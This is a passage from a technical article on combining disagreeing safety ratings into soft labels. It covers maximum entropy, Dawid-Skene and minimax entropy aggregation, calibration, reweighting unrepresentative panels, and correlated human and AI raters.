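The remaining repair subtracts from the entropy a penalty for missing the estimates. The table compares all seven repairs for the original estimates and for two variations.

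| Repair | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest equal tolerance | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Highest entropy between the lowest and highest estimates | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Entropy minus half the summed squared violations | 0.457 | 0.429 | 0.332 |
| Arithmetic average | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.100 |
| Average weighted by entropy | 0.388 | 0.361 | 0.100 |
| Geometric average | 0.386 | 0.287 | 0.100 |
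| Estimate with the highest entropy | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 |

Maximum entropy does little to justify these numbers. The smallest tolerance leaves only one label, so there is nothing to maximize. The arithmetic and geometric averages minimize a distance from the raters' estimates, and people used both long before anyone applied them to harm labels. Entropy has the most influence in the last row, where it gives bad results. When the third rater lowers their estimate from 0.9 to 0.7, the label rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

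The original arguments for the principle don't extend easily to this problem either. Wilmers proposes a generalization of maximum entropy for agents who contradict each other, but leaves open whether any argument from counting possible states could support it or a rival generalization.

The arithmetic average, 0.4, at least has a clear rationale. If exactly one rater is right and each is equally likely to be, 0.4 is the probability that a randomly chosen adult would call the response unsafe, and it minimizes the expected log loss. A developer who worries more about the worst case might prefer 0.5, because its avoidable loss is at most 0.368 nats whichever rater is right, while that of 0.4 reaches 0.551 nats if the third rater is right.

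The better average also depends on how the developer scores labels. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains that the Brier score leads to the arithmetic average and log loss to the geometric one, although swapping the arguments of the relative entropy gives the arithmetic average again. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites evidence that geometric averaging performs very well on real-world data.

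Forecasters often push an average towards the nearest extreme, 0 or 1. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) calls this extremizing and notes that it is widely used to improve predictions. For example, doubling the log odds of 0.4 lowers the probability to 0.308. The penalized label instead moves towards 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.457.

Extremizing makes sense when several people each hold part of the evidence about something that will either happen or not. It is harder to justify for a population share, because the true share may be an intermediate value such as 0.4. It could suit a label that predicts whether a written policy prohibits the response, since the correct answer is yes or no.

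### How the penalty sets the answer

The penalized label maximizes

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) − (w/2)[(p − 0.1)² + (p − 0.2)² + (p − 0.9)²],

where p is the probability of "unsafe" and w is the weight of the penalty. The derivative of the entropy is ln[(1 − p)/p]. The derivative of the penalty is w times the sum of the three differences, or 3w(p − 0.4). Setting the two equal gives

ln[(1 − p)/p] = 3w(p − 0.4).

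At p = 0.4 the left side is positive and the right side is zero. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero and the right side is positive. The solution therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and w determines where.

| Penalty weight w | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.500 | 0.493 | 0.457 | 0.412 | 0.401 |

With no penalty, the developer ignores the raters, and with a very large one, the label is the arithmetic average. Using "half the summed squared violations" as the penalty means choosing a weight of w = 1, which is not a neutral default.

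The equation uses only the number of estimates and their average, so it can move the label away from the raters' estimates even when they all agree. Three raters who all said 0.4 would get the same label, 0.457, although 0.4 would satisfy all of them. If all three said 0.1, the label would be 0.332, more than three times their estimate.

Maximizing entropy pulls the label towards 0.5 because it treats the uniform distribution as the starting point. If the developer instead minimizes relative entropy from a 5% base rate, plus the same penalty with w = 1, the label for the original estimates falls from 0.457 to 0.111. This changes the label much more than switching between the arithmetic and geometric averages does.

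### Relaxed constraints and regularized multipliers

Machine-learning researchers have also used relaxed constraints to prevent overfitting. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) uses them to map where bird species live from a limited number of sightings. Because sample averages almost never equal the true ones, the method requires only that the model's expected values come close to the sample averages.

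Relaxing a constraint is provably equivalent to penalizing large values of its Lagrange multiplier, and the form of the relaxation determines the form of the penalty.

| Condition on an expected value | Penalty on its multiplier λ | Equivalent prior for λ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the target | none | none |
| Within β of the target | β times the absolute value of λ | Laplace (sharply peaked at 0) |
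| Any value, at a cost of (violation)²/(2α) | αλ²/2 | Gaussian (bell curve) |

The three raters show why the two are equivalent. Give each rater i a multiplier λi, and let the odds of "unsafe" be e^(λ1 + λ2 + λ3). For squared violations, the developer can find the label by minimizing

ln(1 + e^(λ1 + λ2 + λ3)) − (0.1λ1 + 0.2λ2 + 0.9λ3) + (α/2)(λ1² + λ2² + λ3²).

Setting the derivative with respect to each multiplier to zero gives λi = (estimate i − p)/α, so each multiplier is proportional to the difference between that rater's estimate and the label. With α = 1, the multipliers are −0.357, −0.257 and 0.443. They add up to −0.172, which is the log odds of 0.457, the same label as before. The earlier weight w is 1/α.

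Without the penalty, the expression has no minimum, because raising λ3 by s and lowering λ1 by s reduces it by 0.8s, however large s is, while leaving their sum and the label unchanged. A tolerance of β adds a penalty of 2βs, which stops the decline once β reaches 0.4. This is the same threshold that made the equal-tolerance repair possible.

The equivalence also connects this method to Caticha's correction for small samples, which puts a bell-curve prior on λ. In both cases, the developer expresses doubt about a constraint by limiting how strongly it can affect the label.

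Dudík and colleagues prove guarantees for the relaxed method. For n averages of quantities between 0 and 1, estimated from m independent samples, they give a tolerance for which the expected log loss exceeds that of any chosen distribution in the same exponential family by at most

(sum of the absolute values of that distribution's multipliers) × √(2 ln(2n/δ)/m),

with probability at least 1 − δ.

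This is useful for large samples but not for ten harm ratings. If the population's mean severity is 1 on the scale from 0 to 4, the 95% bound is about 1.94 nats, which is more than the entire loss of a uniform label (1.609 nats). With a thousand raters, the bound would fall to 0.19 nats.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to the three estimates. It requires samples drawn independently from the target distribution, so that any violation is sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows. A rater's estimate of 0.9 isn't a random draw from a distribution centred on the true share, and asking more people with the same misconception wouldn't bring the average closer to the truth. Dudík and colleagues can base their tolerances on the variance in the sample, but the developer has no similar way to decide how far to trust three guesses.

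### Opinions as evidence

The alternative is to treat opinions as evidence from people who are sometimes wrong, rather than as constraints on the answer. Levy and Delic proposed a maximum-entropy version of this approach in 1994. Myung, Ramamoorti and Bailey (1996), in *Maximum Entropy Aggregation of Expert Predictions*, developed it for experts who predict an uncertain event.

Their method assigns a probability to every combination of the actual outcome and the experts' predictions. One set of constraints fixes each expert's competence, based on the distance between predictions and outcomes. For yes-or-no predictions, competence can be the share that are correct. Another set fixes the dependence between pairs of experts, who may have similar training or rely on the same sources. The developer maximizes entropy over the combinations, then looks up the probability of the outcome given the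 experts' predictions.

If the only constraints are on competence, the solution has a simple form. Each correct prediction multiplies a combination's probability by c/(1 − c), where c is that expert's competence. Suppose two raters with a competence of 0.6 vote "safe" and one with a competence of 0.9 votes "unsafe". The odds of "unsafe" are

(0.9/0.1) / [(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4)] = 9/2.25 = 4,

so its probability is 80%, despite the majority for "safe". This agrees with a standard result that *Towards Group Learning* (2022) cites, that the most accurate vote among independent experts weights each by the log odds of their competence.

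Maximizing entropy adds two assumptions here. The raters' errors are independent, because no constraint links them, and "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely before anyone votes. Either assumption can be wrong. If the first two raters always vote the same way, their votes count as one and the probability of "unsafe" rises from 80% to 86%. If instead only 5% of responses are unsafe, the probability falls from 80% to 17%.

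Independence is a doubtful default assumption about raters. Basili and Pratelli cite studies in which correlations between expert forecasts exceeded 0.80. They also note that the maximum-entropy solution has a closed formula only when experts are fully dependent or fully independent, and otherwise requires numerical methods.

Harm raters may give probabilities instead of votes, which creates another difficulty. Fouss and Saerens (2004), in *A maximum entropy approach to multiple classifiers combination*, object that Myung and colleagues' formula conditions on an expert's decision, when an expert who says 0.9 hasn't made one. They interpret 0.9 as the proportion of times the expert would choose that answer. Their constraints then fix three things:

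- how often each expert would choose each answer
- how often each expert's choice is correct
- how often each pair of experts would choose the same answer

Estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 describe three people's choices, so they no longer contradict each other directly. The final label is the probability of the outcome, averaged over all the choices the experts might make.

Fouss and Saerens give an example in which two experts assign an outcome a probability of 0.3 and are right 70% of the time, while a third assigns it 0.8. They vary the third expert's reliability and find no solution once that expert is right more than 80% of the time. Someone who chooses an outcome with probability a, when its actual probability is q, must be wrong at least |q − a| of the time. The first two experts are wrong 30% of the time, so q can be at most 0.6. But if the third is right more than 80% of the time,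 q must be above 0.6.

If the third expert is also right 70% of the time, q must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and maximizing entropy gives 0.520. A weighted average of the three opinions gives 0.467. Most of the difference comes from the reliability figures, which rule out any value below 0.5, rather than from maximizing entropy.

The same calculation for the three raters who said 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 shows that they can't each be right more than 60% of the time. At exactly 60%, the only possible label is 0.5. This is equivalent to the equal-tolerance repair, because a reliability of 60% lets the label differ from each estimate by at most 0.4. At 55%, the label can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, and maximizing entropy gives 0.493.

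Fouss and Saerens think users should normally revise contradictory figures. For users who want an answer anyway, they suggest allowing ranges for the reliabilities or minimizing the total shortfall from the stated values. If the developer believes each of the three raters is right 80% of the time, every label from 0.3 to 0.4 has the same minimum total shortfall. A label of 0.3 puts the entire shortfall on the third rater, whose reliability drops from 80% to 40%. That may be unfair to the one rater who recognized a coded threat.

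Fouss and Saerens illustrate their method only with simulations, and say it still needs to be compared with standard techniques on real classifiers. The method's description of opinions also fits harm estimates poorly, because a rater who thinks 90 out of 100 adults would object may be quite sure of that estimate, and wouldn't call the response safe one time in ten.

### Measuring competence

All these methods require knowing how often each rater is right. In structured expert elicitation, researchers find this out by asking experts questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the usual procedure, Cooke's method. Each expert's weight is proportional to a calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is lower for answers close to uniform. Kern-Isberner and Rödder's weights do nearly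 the reverse, giving vague experts more influence.

Whether a developer can do the same for harm ratings depends on the target. If the label should follow a written policy, specialists can rule on a set of test items. If it should predict the population share, the developer can ask raters to estimate shares that a large panel has already supplied, such as those in DICES-350. If it should reflect actual harm, the outcomes are usually unknown. When raters report their own view, there may be no correct answer. A person who finds a response unsafe is part of the population the label describes, so giving that person's vote less weight for disagreeing with others would distort the estimated population share.

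When the correct answers are unknown, a rater's competence can be estimated by agreement with other raters. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) calls this "pseudo competence" and warns that it depends on how competent the other raters are. In DICES-350, a rater who always sided with the crowd's majority would score very high on this measure but would match the in-house specialists on only 66% of conversations.

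Scoring raters by their average agreement with the others can even rank the most accurate rater last. If the three raters with competences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 make independent errors, the best rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while each of the others has an average agreement of 55%. The large difference in competence almost disappears. If the two weaker raters share a misconception and always vote the same way, their average agreement rises to 79%, while the best rater's stays at 58%.

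## Maximum entropy with a hidden true label

Average agreement barely distinguished the most accurate of the three raters from the others, even when all errors were independent. But the agreement rates of individual pairs contain more information. Let d be twice a rater's competence minus 1, so d is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. If every response has one correct answer, two raters with independent errors agree (1 + d1 × d2)/2 of the time.

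The two weaker raters, each with a competence of 0.6, agree on 52% of responses, and each agrees with the best rater on 58%. The pairwise products of the d values are therefore 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16. The only positive solution is d = 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives the correct competences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9.

This depends heavily on independence. If the two weaker raters always vote the same way, the same equations give each of them a competence of 1 and the best rater a competence of 0.58. Every label would then match the two raters' shared vote with complete certainty, and 40% of the labels would be wrong.

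### The Dawid-Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the general version of this idea in 1979. In their model, every item has one true category, which nobody observes. Every rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer to items in each true category. Once the true category is fixed, the raters' answers are independent.

Suppose a lenient rater correctly labels 95% of safe responses but only 60% of unsafe ones. When this rater says "unsafe", the odds that the response is unsafe rise by a factor of 12 (0.6/0.05). When the rater says "safe", those odds fall by a factor of only 2.4 (0.95/0.4). A majority vote gives both answers the same weight.

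The model assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every item in a category. But some items are harder to label than others, as Gao and Zhou (2013) note in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*. An open death threat and a veiled one may both be unsafe, but more raters will miss the veiled one.

### Maximizing entropy over the raters' errors

*Learning from the Wisdom of Crowds by Minimax Entropy* (Zhou, Platt and colleagues, 2012) used maximum entropy to allow for such differences. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2015) developed the method into the form described here.

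Suppose for now that the developer knows the true categories. The unknowns are the probabilities that rater i gives answer k to item j when its true category is c. Each pair of a rater and an item has its own distribution, but the developer sees at most one rating from it. Maximum entropy fills the gap, subject to two sets of constraints:

- For each rater, the expected number of times they give each answer to items in each true category equals the observed number.
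- For each item, the expected number of raters who give each answer equals the observed number.

If a rater called 15 out of 20 unsafe responses unsafe, the first set alone would give that rater a 75% chance of recognizing any unsafe response. This is the Dawid-Skene model. The second set alone would give every rater the same chance on a given response, equal to the vote share. With both sets, the solution is

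P(answer k from rater i on item j, if the true category is c) = exp[σi(c, k) + τj(c, k)] / Z.

Here σi is the rater's term, τj is the item's term, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Both terms are Lagrange multipliers, like λ in the earlier examples. With only two answers, adding the terms is equivalent to multiplying odds. In this invented example, a veiled threat divides every rater's odds of answering correctly by three.

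| Rater | Chance of recognizing an ordinary unsafe response | Chance of recognizing a veiled threat |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% (odds of 9) | 75% (odds of 3) |
| Careless | 75% (odds of 3) | 50% (odds of 1) |

Zhou and colleagues also derive this formula without entropy, from a principle that the statistician Georg Rasch applied to educational tests. The principle is that a comparison of two items' difficulty shouldn't depend on which raters took part, and a comparison of two raters' ability shouldn't depend on which items they saw. This is reasonable for exams but less reasonable for harm ratings. A coded threat that most raters miss may be obvious to members of the group it targets, and no single item term can describe it for both groups of raters.

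Counts from a few ratings are unreliable, so Zhou and colleagues relax the constraints much as Dudík and colleagues do. This relaxation penalizes large rater and item terms. Zhou and colleagues suggest making the penalty on item terms larger than the one on rater terms by a factor equal to the number of ratings per rater divided by the number of ratings per item.

In a typical safety dataset, each rater might judge 200 responses as safe or unsafe, and each response might get three ratings. With the middle of the five penalty strengths that Zhou and colleagues tried, an item term can then change the odds of an answer by at most about 2%. The full method is almost the same as Dawid-Skene with a penalty on the rater terms, because three ratings give very little information about how difficult a response is.

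### Minimizing entropy over the true labels

The developer doesn't know the true labels, so the method searches for the ones that make the maximum entropy smallest, meaning the raters' answers look as predictable as possible. If a rater called five responses unsafe and five safe, those answers are perfectly predictable from labels that match them but look like coin flips if the labels are unrelated to them.

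The 2012 paper minimizes the maximum entropy over possible labels because this also minimizes the error. As shown earlier, the error of a maximum-entropy distribution is its own entropy minus the entropy of the true distribution. The same formula holds for the distributions of raters' answers. The true distributions don't depend on which labels the developer tries, so the labels affect the error only through the maximum entropy.

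The proof assumes that the constraints hold for the distributions that produce the ratings. When the constraints are relaxed, Zhou and colleagues can show only that the method minimizes an upper bound on the error. In both cases, the error concerns how well the model describes the raters' behaviour, so labels that explain the ratings well can still conflict with the written policy.

Substituting the formula for the raters' answers back into the problem shows that the method is a form of maximum likelihood. It chooses the rater terms, the item terms and the label probabilities Q to maximize

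Σj Σc Qj(c) ln Lj(c),

where Lj(c) is the probability of all the ratings that item j received if its true category is c.

### How the labels become soft

This version of the method can produce only hard labels. For each item, the sum is a weighted average of the values of ln L, and a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest value. Suppose a response's ratings have a probability of 0.020 if it is safe and 0.019 if it is unsafe. The two probabilities are almost equal, but the method labels the response 100% safe.

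To get soft labels, Zhou and colleagues added the entropy of the labels to the quantity they maximized. Each label probability is then proportional to L, so the response in the example is 51% safe and 49% unsafe. This is Bayes' theorem with equal prior probabilities for the categories.

The softness therefore comes from an extra term. If its weight is w, the probabilities are proportional to L^(1/w), which is temperature scaling with T = w. Zhou and colleagues use a weight of 1, which gives the correct posterior probabilities if the model of the raters' errors is right and the categories are equally common. If only 5% of responses are unsafe, the probability of "unsafe" in the example should be just under 5%, not 49%.

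The labels and the error terms depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Use each item's vote share as its first label.
2. Keep the labels fixed and fit the rater and item terms to the ratings.
3. Keep the terms fixed and recalculate each label with Bayes' theorem.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

This is essentially the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which is also the usual way to fit the Dawid-Skene model. It can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Every solution also has a mirror image that fits the ratings equally well, with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped in all the true labels and the error terms reversed to match. Starting from the vote shares favours the solution in which most raters are usually right, but the ratings don't prove that they are.

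### The version for severity scales

On a severity scale, raters confuse neighbouring scores more often than distant ones. *Aggregating Ordinal Labels from Crowds by Minimax Conditional Entropy* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2014) builds this into its constraints. For each threshold on the scale, such as 3, the method records only whether the true score is below it and whether the rating is below it. This gives four possible outcomes, and the expected number of each must match the observed number for every rater and every item.

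For scores from 0 to 4, this reduces the free parameters in each rater's term from 20 to 8. The reduction relies on the strong assumption that a rater's odds of choosing 4 over 3 are the same for every response whose true severity is below 4, whether it is harmless or a 3. Large errors are still rare, because the odds multiply at each step. For a harmless response, if a rater is a quarter as likely to choose each score as the one below it, a 4 is 1/256 as likely as a 0.

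### Results on crowd labels

Zhou and colleagues' 2015 comparison used seven datasets. The table gives the percentage of items that each method labelled incorrectly.

| Dataset | Categories | Ratings per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene with EM | Minimax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species in photographs | 2 | 39 | 24.07 | 10.19 | 8.33 |
| Prices of household items | 7 | 155 | 67.50 | 65.00 | 67.50 |
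| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2 | 10 | 10.31 | 7.25 | 7.50 |
| Order of two events | 2 | 10 | 6.39 | 5.84 | 5.63 |
| Age of a face | 7 | 10 | 34.88 | 39.62 | 31.14 |
| Relevance of web search results | 5 | about 6 | 26.93 | 16.92 | 11.12 |
| Web spam | 2 | about 13 | 19.80 | 13.42 | 12.75 |

Minimax entropy made fewer errors than Dawid-Skene on five datasets. It made about 85 fewer on faces and about 155 fewer on search results, but the difference on the other three was only one or two items. In some later comparisons on other data, Dawid-Skene did as well or better.

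On the search task, the average worker gave the wrong rating 63% of the time, and the method reduced the error rate to 11% without using any correct answers.

The method can't correct an error that nearly all raters share, because the shared error looks like the truth. In the price dataset, the students all tended to guess too low, and even 155 guesses per item didn't help. Crowd safety ratings could have the same problem if the target is a company's policy, since the crowd in DICES-350 was more lenient than the in-house specialists.

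The version for ordered scales also had mixed results. It had the lowest mean squared error of the methods compared on prices (1.466) and search results (0.384). On ages, its error was 0.794, worse than majority vote (0.730) and much worse than the version that ignores the order (0.605).

Guo and Kwok (2016), in *Aggregating Crowdsourced Ordinal Labels via Bayesian Clustering*, tested the ordered version on a task closer to safety rating. Crowd workers rated websites as suitable for general audiences, requiring parental guidance, restricted or pornographic. On average, the ordered version gave wrong ratings a probability of 0.230, slightly lower than the 0.241 for majority vote, and Dawid-Skene gave them 0.271. The ordered version's performance deteriorated significantly when workers rated fewer items. Guo and Kwok's own method, which groups similar workers and pools information about them,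 deteriorated less.

### Are the probabilities calibrated?

For the search results, Zhou and colleagues also reported how often labels were wrong at each level of probability. They used the version of the method for ordered scales and took the consensus of nine search experts as the correct answer.

| Probability of the chosen rating | Search results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 173 | 58.4% |
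| 0.5–0.6 | 291 | 61.9% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 292 | 80.1% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 313 | 92.0% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 406 | 98.0% |
| 0.9–1 | 1,178 | 99.9% |

Labels with higher probabilities were wrong less often, so the labels had good resolution. But they were underconfident, because labels with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 were wrong only 8% of the time, and those between 0.8 and 0.9 only 2%. Even if every probability were at the top of its range, the expected calibration error would be about 4.5 percentage points.

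One likely reason is the penalty on the rater and item terms, which makes each rating count for less. Other models of this kind are usually overconfident. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 39 datasets with human ratings, including ratings of toxic comments. Dawid-Skene and GLAD, another model with a difficulty for each item, were both overconfident, with average calibration errors of 13.6% and 13.7%. Vote shares were underconfident, with an error of 12.0%.

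Singer and colleagues prove that the exact posterior probability is calibrated if the ratings come from the assumed model. The overconfidence therefore suggests that the fitted models are wrong, and dependence between raters is an obvious possible cause. If ten people make the same mistake for the same reason, a model that assumes independence treats their ratings as ten independent pieces of evidence. The problem also affects AI judges, which may share prompts and weaknesses. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between them.

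Temperature scaling reduced Dawid-Skene's error from 13.6% to 5.9%, but it reduced the vote shares' error only from 12.0% to 10.6%. To use this correction, a developer needs some items whose correct labels are known.

### Maximizing entropy over the labels instead

A small set of known labels also allows a more direct use of maximum entropy. In *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method*, An and Dasgupta (2024) study a method that uses such a set to estimate a range for each rater's accuracy. It then chooses the labels for all the other items together, maximizing their total entropy while keeping every rater's expected accuracy within its range. Zhou and colleagues' original method instead looks for the labels that minimize entropy.

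With a single rater whose accuracy is between 75% and 90%, and no other constraints, each label assigns the rater's answer a probability of 75%, the lowest accuracy in that range. An and Dasgupta prove that the method minimizes the worst-case log loss over all the labels that the accuracy ranges allow. As the ranges narrow around the true accuracies, the method's labels approach the best labels of their mathematical form. The simplest Dawid-Skene model, which gives each rater one accuracy, produces labels of the same form, but fitting it with EM can miss the best ones.

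An and Dasgupta tested the method on ten datasets, with 100 known labels each. The raters were mostly simple rules or small models rather than people. The method had a lower log loss than the simplest Dawid-Skene model on all ten datasets, often by a wide margin. On a cancer dataset, for example, its loss was 0.68 nats, compared with 4.46 for Dawid-Skene. But always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693, so the method did well there mainly by giving probabilities close to 50%.

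The comparison isn't quite fair, because Dawid-Skene used no known labels. Still, for a developer who can get a specialist to check 100 responses, this method is a better-founded use of maximum entropy than constraining the mean of ten ratings. Its constraints come from comparing raters with correct answers, and the ranges allow for sampling error.

### Confidence in a verdict and the share of people who agree

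Even a perfectly calibrated probability from these models doesn't estimate the population share. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time, errors are independent, and "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand. Every vote then multiplies the odds of the category it supports by 0.7/0.3. In each row below, 60% of the raters chose the majority category.

| Raters | Votes | Vote share of the majority | Probability that the majority is right |
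|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 0.6 | 0.845 |
| 20 | 12 to 8 | 0.6 | 0.967 |
| 70 | 42 to 28 | 0.6 | 0.99999 |

Only the difference between the two counts matters, so a 42–28 split gives the same probability as a unanimous panel of 14. More raters push the probability towards 0 or 1, while the vote share settles near the population share. The last column would badly mislead a developer who wants to know how many people would object to the response.

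The reverse mistake explains why Singer and colleagues found that vote shares were underconfident. If raters are right 70% of the time, the vote share of the correct category stays near 0.7 in a very large panel, even though the majority is almost certainly right. They prove that vote shares from large crowds can be calibrated to the true category only if the raters are almost always right.

An item term makes the label less certain but doesn't solve the problem. If the term lowers the raters' accuracy on this response to 60%, which matches the observed split, the majority still has a 99.7% probability of being right.

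The ten severity ratings used earlier (seven 0s, one 2 and two 4s) show the same effect. If raters are right 70% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other scores, the probability that the true severity is 4 is about 0.0014%, so under this model the two reports of severe harm are almost certainly mistakes.

With large panels, a developer can check whether this is plausible. If each of 70 raters had a 70% chance of being right on every response, the panel would split evenly or favor the wrong label on fewer than one response in 1,000. Frequent even splits would show that some responses are much harder than others, or that people disagree about what counts as harmful.

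The item terms can help find such responses. *Curriculum Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition from Crowdsourced Labels* (2018) uses them to measure difficulty when ordering training examples. A safety developer with enough ratings per response could use the terms to decide which responses to send to a specialist, or which parts of a policy to rewrite.

### When one true label is a fair assumption

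Some safety questions do have a single answer. If a policy prohibits revealing a private person's home address, a response either reveals one or doesn't, and a rater who overlooks an address has made a mistake. The probability of a violation should then approach 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates.

The assumption is also reasonable for less mechanical rules if the raters know the policy, try to apply it rather than their own views, and could in principle accept a correction. The people who wrote the policy should be able to decide the hard cases. Without their decisions, the hidden category is only the one that best explains the ratings.

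A developer who uses these models to enforce a policy should therefore have specialists label a random sample of responses. The developer could use those labels to estimate the base rate, check whether the crowd errs in one direction, and correct the model's confidence.

The assumption fails if the question is "Would you find this response offensive?", because 28 people who say yes and 42 who say no may all be reporting their own reactions correctly.

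## Where safety ratings break the assumptions

When raters report their own reactions, a soft label estimates how a larger population would react, and its accuracy depends on how well the constraints describe that population. Constraints taken from ratings are reliable if the raters resemble the target population, judge independently, use the scale in the same way and answer the same question. Safety ratings often break at least one of these assumptions. Maximizing entropy can't correct the resulting errors, because it treats the constraints as true.

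### Panels that don't match the population

Suppose 20% of one group and 80% of another would call a response unsafe, and each group makes up half of the target population. Then 50% of the population would call it unsafe. If 70% of the raters come from the first group and 30% from the second, the expected share of unsafe votes is 38% (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8). The 12-point error is the first group's overrepresentation on the panel (20 points) multiplied by the difference between the groups (60 points). Hiring more raters in the same proportions wouldn't reduce it.

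Survey researchers correct for this with post-stratification. They weight each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Here the weights are 0.71 for the first group and 1.67 for the second, and the weighted share is 50%.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a version of this on 3,000 tweets. They simulated two equally common types of people, one more likely than the other to find a tweet offensive. They then trained classifiers on balanced panels, panels with too many lenient raters, and an unbalanced panel in which they had duplicated the underrepresented type's ratings.

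The unbalanced panels made the classifiers' probabilities less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grew with the difference between the two types. Duplicating ratings removed most of this loss. As in Bisharat and colleagues' study of Instagram comments, the F1 scores hardly differed.

The simulation suited reweighting because the two types were the only source of systematic disagreement and the researchers knew everyone's type. Even so, for hate speech, which was much rarer than offensive language, duplication improved the results only on tweets that divided the raters.

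To reweight the ratings, the developer needs to know the raters' traits and how common those traits are in the target population, and the traits have to predict the ratings. Eckman and colleagues note that raters don't always describe themselves accurately.

Weights also make small panels noisier. With seven raters from the first group and three from the second, the weighted panel is about as informative as 8.4 equally weighted raters, and half of the label depends on the three raters from the second group. Weighting can't recover a group's views if a small panel happens to include nobody from that group.

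The rater traits that matter vary with the content. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares how demographic groups judged the safety of AI-generated images. South Asian raters flagged several violent and explicit images that other raters missed, and Black raters did the same for violent ones. White raters missed 17 cases of bias that non-white raters flagged. Generation Z raters caught more bias than older raters, but age made little difference for violent or explicit images. A developer who raised every label by a few points to compensate for missing groups would therefore get many labels wrong. Weighting the votes on each image avoids this if the panel includes raters from those groups.

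### Raters who make the same errors

Ten raters provide ten separate pieces of evidence only if their departures from the population share are unrelated. This may not be true if they work in the same office, took the same training or discussed the items. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the number of independent raters that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

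where n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are worth about 2.7. A hundred are worth 3.3, and no number can exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3.

For example, suppose 40% of the population would call a response unsafe, but a developer recruits every rater from one of many outsourcing sites. If ratings from people at the same site have a correlation of 0.3, the share at a typical site differs from 40% by about 27 points. Hiring more people at one site measures that site's opinion more precisely but barely improves the estimate for the population. The standard error for the population is 30 points with ten raters and 27 with a hundred, compared with 15 and 5 points if the raters were independent.

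This changes the labels considerably. If ten independent raters all say "safe", the range method described earlier gives "unsafe" a probability of 26%, the upper end of its range. If the ten are worth only 2.7 independent raters, the upper end rises to 67%. The range then includes 50%, so maximum entropy gives 50%. Under Laplace's rule, the probability rises from 8% to 21%.

The clearest evidence of shared errors comes from AI judges, which developers increasingly use alongside or instead of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, and took the majority verdict of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94%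 if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Changing how the votes were combined barely helped. The Dawid-Skene model did slightly worse than a simple majority on these pairs, and across four datasets the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

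The same calculation does not carry over directly to people. Kohli also reports that ten human raters are worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, but the ten labels were drawn at random from the human votes on each pair, so they are independent by construction. Kish's formula gives less than ten because some pairs are harder than others and errors cluster on them. Ten votes are still worth ten for estimating how the population would judge one particular pair. Difficulty probably explains some of the correlation between AI judges too, but their correlation was much higher (0.33 to 0.39, against about 0.08 to 0.16 for the human draws).

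To measure harmful dependence between people, a developer therefore has to compare how far their ratings depart from the population share, rather than the raw ratings. This requires recording where each rater came from and having several raters from each source judge the same items. Recruiting more widely reduces the dependence. If the ten raters came in pairs from five sites, and only people at the same site were correlated, they would be equivalent to 7.7 independent raters instead of 2.7.

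### Strict and lenient raters

Two raters can agree about which responses are worse and still give very different scores. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a study of harm to people with disabilities, four raters scored 175 prompts for harm from 1 to 5. They ranked the harm categories almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.99), but their median scores ranged from 2 to 4.

That difference matters when each item goes to only one or two raters. If a lenient rater gives a prompt a score of 2 and the developer uses that score as the mean, the maximum-entropy label assigns the highest score a probability of 4.8%. If a strict rater gives the same prompt a 4, the probability is 45.9%.

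The usual remedy is to estimate how strict each rater is. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a standard model for this, in which

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + noise.

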